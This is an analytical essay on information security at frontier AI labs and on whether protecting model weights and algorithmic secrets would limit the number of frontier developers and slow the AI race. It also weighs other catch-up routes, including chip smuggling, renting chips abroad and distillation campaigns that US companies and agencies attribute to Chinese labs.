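# Information security at AI labs, the number of frontier developers and the AI race

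## What lab security protects and how it could limit the number of developers

Information security at frontier AI companies is the set of measures meant to keep outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying, altering or destroying what the companies hold. The companies have ordinary commercial reasons to care about it. It also affects how many organisations compete at the frontier, because a rival or foreign intelligence service that copies a leading model can catch up without doing the work of developing it. Some people who worry about an AI race therefore think security would slow it, since fewer competitors would be close enough to race if nobody could steal the best models. Others expect security to have no effect on the race's speed, or even to increase it.

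A frontier developer is an organisation whose best AI model matches the most capable models in the world or is at most a few months behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. The lead is the amount of time by which the most advanced developer is ahead of the next one.

### What a thief would want

To train a model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an adversary could match the results of years of work and vast spending by stealing that file.

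Using stolen weights costs far less than training a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs and, besides the weights, needs only the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words of text.

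That second requirement is easy to underrate because one short answer costs only half a cent. An organisation that wants to serve millions of customers, or to run a hundred thousand copies of a model on research, needs a great many chips, and stealing a file does not provide them. A stolen model also becomes outdated, since the thief gets one version while the victim trains the next. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them would do little for China. He feared the theft of a model good enough to do AI research, because the thief could use it to develop its successor.

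Lab security also protects algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models more efficiently. Aschenbrenner considered them more valuable than the chips that US export controls keep from China. He estimated that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so two years of unshared progress would be equivalent to having a cluster of chips ten times as large. This estimate is an extrapolation, and it holds only for methods that rivals do not discover independently in the meantime.

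Secrets of this kind are harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a copy is slow to move and easier to notice, and few of the people who use a model need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that the know-how is spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it fits into a brief conversation. It mainly recommends compartmentalisation, in which each employee sees only the part that their work requires.

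Training data comes third. RAND gave it less weight because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers who also sell to others, so developers alone cannot protect much of it.

Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from copying model weights. It makes sense only for a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer and which others can use only through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is nothing left to steal. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A short lag would make stolen weights worth little, because the thief could wait for an open-weight model instead. A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means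 training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI calls this "adversarial distillation" when someone does it systematically and without permission, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well a company protects its weights nearly always use the scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system should be able to withstand.

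| Level | What a system at this level can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more skilled hackers who aim at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
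| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The levels are cumulative, and the steps between them are uneven. A company at SL2 is still exposed to its own staff, whom RAND counted among the biggest risks at that level. SL4 and SL5 may defend against the same state, but they differ in how much effort it puts into stealing the model weights. RAND's SL4 covers the kind of operation that a top agency can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the few on which it spares no resources. A company at SL4 could therefore be safe for years and stop being safe when a foreign government made AI its top priority.

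The defender's effort also rises steeply. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

It is unclear how precise the upper levels are. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An "SL4" in a company's plans is therefore best read as an informed guess about which attackers its security would keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have proposed a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic secrets, and its upper levels restrict staff members' travel, remote work and communication.

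### Where the companies stand

Early in 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team and now heads the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) thought these companies needed SL5 because he expected the strongest states to make them a priority target.

The latest outside security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Financial Times reported on in December 2026, did not rate them much higher. The reviews put both companies at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gave the same account and singled out China. If the scale is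 RAND's or close to it, both companies can hold off ordinary criminals and perhaps most insiders but cannot count on holding off a major state.

Anthropic's own claims are compatible with that. When it tightened its protections in May 2025 under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic described the weights as the essence of a model's intelligence and said the aim was to prevent their theft. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company now hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", a goal that leaves out some attackers. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety policies, noted that the ASL-3 standard excluded state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic and some insiders with access to the systems that handle weights. The blog objected most to the second exception, because an outsider who can hack an employee gets that employee's access.

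For more dangerous models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can automate the work of large research teams. For that point, Anthropic itself promises research projects on extreme security, close monitoring of its internal development and other measures, but no particular level of security. Its stated reason is that if one careful developer stopped to put protections in place while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

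According to its roadmap, Anthropic wants to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the outside world were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of such environments, mainly to measure how much they slow its staff down, and planned to run some models in them soon. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, some months before the date for the security improvements.

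OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less that an outsider could check. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's standard for its "High" risk category too vague to test and guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind only recommended security levels, which ranged from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities. OpenAI seems to have changed course since then. NDTV (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* that staff had complained about lax controls since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from the American intelligence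 services (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most such risk management remains voluntary.

### From better locks to fewer racers

The argument that security would calm the AI race has four parts:

1. Better security makes the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets less likely.
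2. Fewer thefts leave fewer frontier developers.
3. Fewer frontier developers means less racing, which is developing faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if no rival could overtake it.
4. Fewer frontier developers also means less weakest-link risk. This is the risk that the least careful developer sets for everyone, because one failure harms all.

Ladish made an early version of the case in 2022 with Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* argued that protecting the companies working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across the board) would reduce the competitive pressure on them and make it harder for incautious or uncooperative groups to build AGI. These are claims 3 and 4. In his 2024 talk, Ladish added that thieves are likely to be worse than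 average, because an organisation that is willing to steal a model, and feels enough pressure to do it, is unlikely to handle the model with care.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on the size of the United States' lead than on the number of developers. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the country a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would mean a breakneck arms race with no room for safety. AI Lab Watch similarly argues that if a thief can immediately take an AI that greatly accelerates research, its developer cannot put safety first without being overtaken. Both arguments require the leader to use its lead to be more cautious. It could instead use the lead to get further ahead, and better security would not prevent that.

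A theft can shrink the leader's lead without adding a frontier developer. If a company in tenth place steals from the leader, the number of frontier developers rises by one. If the runner-up does, the number stays the same, but the lead may disappear. The first theft is more worrying for someone concerned mainly with weakest-link risk, and the second is perhaps more worrying for someone concerned with racing.

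There are three counterclaims to these four claims. First, a win that nobody can steal is worth more to the winner, so developers may race harder for it. Second, rivals who cannot see what the leader has may fear the worst and rush. Third, expensive security and the secrecy that comes with it may entrench incumbents and give them power and privacy that the public would not otherwise grant.

Some of RAND's experts doubt claim 1, that strong security is possible, at least against the strongest states. Others accept it but do not expect companies to make the necessary sacrifices. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NDTV, wrote that because competition is so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the race that better security is supposed to calm also keeps security weak. AI Lab Watch thinks this can be solved only if all frontier developers improve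 their security together, but says a company cannot prove its level of security to competitors even if it wants to, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners.

Claim 2 looks like the weakest of the four. It holds only if developers depend on theft to reach the frontier, and a rival with enough chips, money and good researchers may get there without stealing anything.

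## Reaching the frontier without stolen weights

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and placed above Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in Arena's general text ranking. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot used distillation and trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. Neither accusation involves stolen weights, and China's embassy called them unfounded.

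If a company can come this close without theft, weight security alone cannot keep the number of frontier developers small. That number also depends on which other routes are open to newcomers and how much they cost. The next section covers one of these routes, distillation.

### Training on one's own chips

A newcomer that trains its own model needs researchers, data, money and the use of a large cluster of chips for months. It then knows how to reproduce the model and improve it. Weight security doesn't prevent this. Export controls can, if they cover the newcomer's country, but Chinese companies still find legal ways around them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI. The cards are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

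K3 is the best recent case, but it is easy to overstate. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But developers tend to publish the benchmarks that suit them, and Heffernan notes that a joint American and British assessment found K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. K3 is probably near the frontier rather than at it.

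### Rebuilding other people's methods

Newcomers can avoid much of the cost of research by using methods that others have already found. They can read about some of these in papers, but they have to reconstruct others from how a product behaves and the little its developer discloses. Reconstructing them takes good researchers and enough chips for experiments.

The main recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in late 2024. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that several other labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as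 many.

A lab can slow its rivals by publishing less and compartmentalising its research. But it cannot sell a product and also hide that it works, and knowing that something is possible tells rivals where to put their effort. *Are open models catching up*, by the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes the same cycle in each era of AI, in which one lab jumps ahead and the others identify and replicate the key advances.

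Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to close a large gap in compute. Even a newcomer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would advance in the meantime. Leading labs can also use whatever DeepSeek publishes, and they have more chips.

### Starting from someone else's open-weight model

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a capable base model, and post-training on less data turns it into a useful assistant, programmer or agent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the first stage.

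In early 2025 DeepSeek further trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own model, R1. R1 had scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The base model therefore limits what further training can achieve. Western companies now do something similar with Chinese models, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies.

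The usual security measures do not block this route. A government could forbid its own companies to publish weights, but it could not recall the copies already in circulation. A newcomer depends on others continuing to publish, and companies sometimes change their policies. Epoch AI describes Meta retreating from open models and Baidu moving towards them after DeepSeek's success. The newcomer also needs chips to run the model, as a thief would.

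### Hiring people who know the methods

Experienced researchers know which methods work at scale and, just as usefully, which ones failed. Newcomers with enough money can gain this knowledge by hiring them, as Meta did in 2025 when it recruited heavily from rivals for its new Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 Epoch AI still considered it too early to judge the result.

Hiring researchers from other labs seems to help rich labs more than poor ones. People have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but Epoch AI found that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But 80,000 Hours adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that a growing number stay there to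 work.

Criminal law can reach employees who take files with them when they leave, but engineers will still remember which experiments failed. Non-compete clauses and long notice periods can slow the spread of this knowledge through hiring, and internal secrecy can limit how much each person knows. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete clauses. Rules that kept foreign researchers out of American labs could backfire, because some of those researchers would then work for the rivals the rules were meant to hold back.

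### Smuggled and rented chips

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines an approach based on indictments and press reports of missing chips with one based on the number of black-market sellers in China and their typical sales. The interval is wide mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000.

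In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly claims that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

Renting chips is easier and generally legal. American rules restrict sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, but they do not stop those companies from using them in data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers. Because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, they carried it on hard drives, 15 in each suitcase, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

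*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 1 million of these are rented, more than come from any other source, including domestic production, legal purchases and smuggling. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. That may be too pessimistic, since a company can do the whole run at one foreign site, as some engineers have planned to do.

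Export controls on physical chips work when governments enforce them. According to 80,000 Hours, after the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Controls on rented chips would also require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic does not affect China's ability to buy or rent chips.

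### What a follower pays

Time also helps newcomers. As methods, data and training techniques improve, developers need less compute to reach any given level of capability. If the compute required falls by a factor *f* each year, a follower that reaches the leader's level *L* months later pays this share of what the leader paid in compute:

*f*^(−*L*/12)

For a follower six months behind, the exponent is −1/2, so the share is 1/√*f*. Two studies from December 2025 give very different values for *f*.

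| Estimate of *f* | Yearly fall in compute | Follower's share after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 6 times | 41% |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 25% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 13% |

If the leader spent $1 billion on compute for a training run, a follower six months later would need about $410 million, $250 million or $130 million.

The first figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined results on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. Within families of models built the same way, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models also gained about 0.297 points a year at constant compute, which is equivalent to the gain from using about 6 times more compute (e^(0.297/0.168)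 ≈ 6).

The 0.168 is the weakest number in this estimate. Ho and colleagues had only three usable model families, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, which gave yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20. Their full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50. At 1 the follower would save nothing, and at 50 it would pay 14% of the full cost.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, and measures how fast the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across all levels is 16× per year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels matter most is 60×. The author expected 20× for the following year,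 with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, which implies a follower's share anywhere from 71% to 7%.

MIRI's method fits the question better because it measures what followers do. But its figure is probably too high, because newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and some may owe part of their ability to distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Both figures depend on assumptions that are hard to test. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of them could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

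A follower benefits from *f* only to the extent that it learns the better methods. If the leading labs kept their methods secret, the follower's *f* would fall towards the rate at which it could find improvements itself. At the threefold yearly gain that Aschenbrenner used, a follower six months behind would pay 58% of what the leader paid. Protecting algorithmic secrets could raise the cost of following considerably, while protecting weights would leave it unchanged.

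### What still limits entry

The formula covers one successful training run, which is a small part of the cost of reaching the frontier. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. The training costs that RAND cited were for single models from 2023. A better guide to the cost of staying in the race is the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent on computing power for research and development since 2024, according to Epoch AI data cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

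Leaders also keep adding chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind leading models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose a follower has one sixteenth of the leader's compute, both grow at that rate, and the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of *f* each year. The follower can then match the leader's models after a delay of *L* months, where (3.3 × *f*)^(*L*/12) = 16. The delay is about 11 months if *f* is 6, 8 months if it is 16, and 6 months if it is 60. This calculation is crude because it assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training, but it suggests that a sixteenfold disadvantage delays a competent follower by less than a year.

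The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, currently estimates that the United States has sixteen times as much training compute as China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report from October 2026. Other counts give smaller ratios because they measure other things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. IFP also expects China's access to compute, including rented chips, to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. Based on compute alone, IFP would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind. The measured gap is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

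China cannot soon replace foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one.

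Spending follows a similar pattern. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China in 2025, but The Next Web (2026) cautions that this figure leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends.

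In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not fully compete at the frontier, although a big algorithmic breakthrough might change that. Moonshot's K3, released three months later, makes this conclusion look a little pessimistic. But K3 is a very large model, so Moonshot may have obtained more chips than outsiders assumed.

Inside the United States, compute is a weaker barrier, at least for rich companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and the leading labs do not use most of it. Any of these companies could pay for a serious attempt to reach the frontier without stealing weights, and Google and Meta already do. Success is less certain, since they would still need the researchers.

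Weight security therefore matters most against organisations that have enough chips to run a frontier model but too few to train one. Chinese labs are the obvious example, and a successful theft could save them months of catching up. Theft would save a rich American company some money and time, but preventing it would not stop the company from reaching the frontier. The claim that fewer thefts leave fewer frontier developers is therefore plausible for labs short of chips but weak for rich companies.

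| Route | Weight security | Secrecy rules | Export controls | Hiring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one's own chips | No effect | Make good methods costlier to find | Main obstacle for Chinese developers, none for American ones | Reduce the supply of experienced staff |
| Rebuilding published or visible methods | No effect | Delay it, probably by months | Leave fewer chips for experiments | Little effect |
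| Starting from an open-weight model | No effect | No effect on the published weights | Limit further training and use | No effect |
| Hiring experienced staff | No effect | Reduce what each leaver knows | No effect | Delay moves where courts enforce them |
| Smuggling chips | No effect | No effect | Work when governments enforce them | No effect |
| Renting chips abroad | No effect | No effect | Mostly do not apply at present | No effect |

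## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

A newcomer can also learn from the leader's product through distillation. The newcomer sends a strong model many questions and tasks, collects the answers and any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the newcomer's model the student.

Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller needs only the model's responses, which the developer sells to customers. Even a company at SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, would be exposed for as long as it sold access to its model.

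"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Google researchers developed "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee. In that method, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to the possible outputs. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies do not show customers enough information to do this. Distillers today mostly have the teacher write training examples instead.

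Most developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they also use distillation to merge several specialised versions of a model into one. Moon (2026) reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that Elon Musk has admitted his company xAI trained on OpenAI's output. The American complaints are about companies that distil secretly and against the seller's terms in order to build a competing model.

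### What the student learns

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, lists four ways a teacher model can help train a student: writing new training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, filtering errors out of existing data, and grading the student's answers.

Some abilities transfer much better than others. In DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen models, the teacher, R1, scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the larger student 62.1% and the smaller one 33.8%, while guessing would give about 25%. Apparently, a small model can learn how to work through a mathematics problem but can store fewer facts. Similarly, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's "mini" models often do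 worse than the larger models on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

The compute that distillation saves therefore depends on which abilities are measured. Epoch AI found that the Qwen students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. A follower that wants to compete at the frontier needs broad abilities, for which the evidence is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. It guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, but less than ten times. If the saving were threefold, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute might be about 7 months behind instead of 11.

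Distillation also leaves the follower with a lot of work. Much of a leading model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and that the student model has to make them itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models, likewise argues that the teacher's data is mostly a starting point and that the big gains come later.

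Lambert writes that outputs from some teachers make the student worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so a distiller has to run experiments to find out which outputs help. An organisation without a capable base model, a cluster of chips and good researchers could buy a billion answers from Claude and still not have a frontier model.

But for an organisation that does have these, distillation is partly a substitute for chips, because the teacher model runs on the seller's hardware and the distiller pays only for what it uses. Lambert thinks getting access to an off-limits model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

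### What American companies and agencies allege

According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported in February 2026 that outsiders had been distilling their models. In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to American senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

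| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Rough volume in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | 130 to 325 billion |
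| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents | 290 to 720 billion |

The last column uses Lambert's guess that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. He made it for Moonshot and MiniMax, so it may not fit the other two.

Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's hidden reasoning, but did not name the company behind it. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models around the time of R1's release, and in 2026 it also accused actors linked to Moonshot. OpenAI, as quoted by CNAS, described Chinese distillation as a "maturing ecosystem" that adapts when OpenAI adds protections.

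Anthropic says it attributed the first three campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

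On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published a joint advisory naming six companies, the four above plus StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the advisory's claims about each company, including that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and that Alibaba extracted Claude and GPT-5 outputs to improve its Qwen models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that DeepSeek allegedly used 12 American models from four companies, and that Moonshot allegedly used 18, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

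The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it spent on data from distillation. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The public evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Anthropic has an interest in accusing its competitors and has not published its logs, so outsiders have to take its attributions largely on trust. But the accounts from several companies and the agencies agree on the main points, and the details about MiniMax would be odd ones to invent. It is reasonable to believe that Chinese labs have collected American models' outputs on a large scale under false names.

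Other evidence supports at least the general picture. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max introduced itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because the web is full of chatbot text and a model can pick up such phrases by accident. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported in November that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found researchers describing how they train on the outputs of American models. Most of this openly documented work produces small models for particular jobs.

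None of this evidence measures how much the collected data improved any released Chinese model. Anthropic could see what MiniMax asked for but not how MiniMax trained on the responses.

### How much it explains

None of the six accused companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the advisory (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

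The Chinese government answered in their place. Its Ministry of Commerce said that the claims were groundless, that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, and that the American position was a double standard. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, also complained that the advisory gave no evidence. The charge of a double standard has some merit, given Musk's admission about xAI. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But those developers are using weights that the Chinese companies chose to publish, while Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

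CNAS thinks distillation matters a great deal, mainly because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market have put money and effort into these campaigns and would be unlikely to do so if they gained nothing. CNAS adds that China has few companies that supply the kind of expert-written training data American labs buy, which suggests that Chinese labs get such data from American models instead.

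The Zyphra essay suggests another explanation. China has plenty of experts who could write such data, but labs may prefer distillation because hiring them is slow, expensive and annoying. If so, perfect defences against distillation would raise Chinese labs' costs and slow them somewhat, but would not stop them.

Lambert is more sceptical than CNAS. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. The volume alone doesn't quite show that he is right, because at 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges would come to nearly 4 billion tokens, about the amount Epoch AI says is enough to distil R1. But DeepSeek seems to have split them among several unrelated purposes, which fits Lambert's guess better than a serious attempt to copy Claude.

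Lambert took the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously. He wrote that their combined 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, compared with 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to those labs' abilities. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argued that its effect was shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, and needs good examples to start from.

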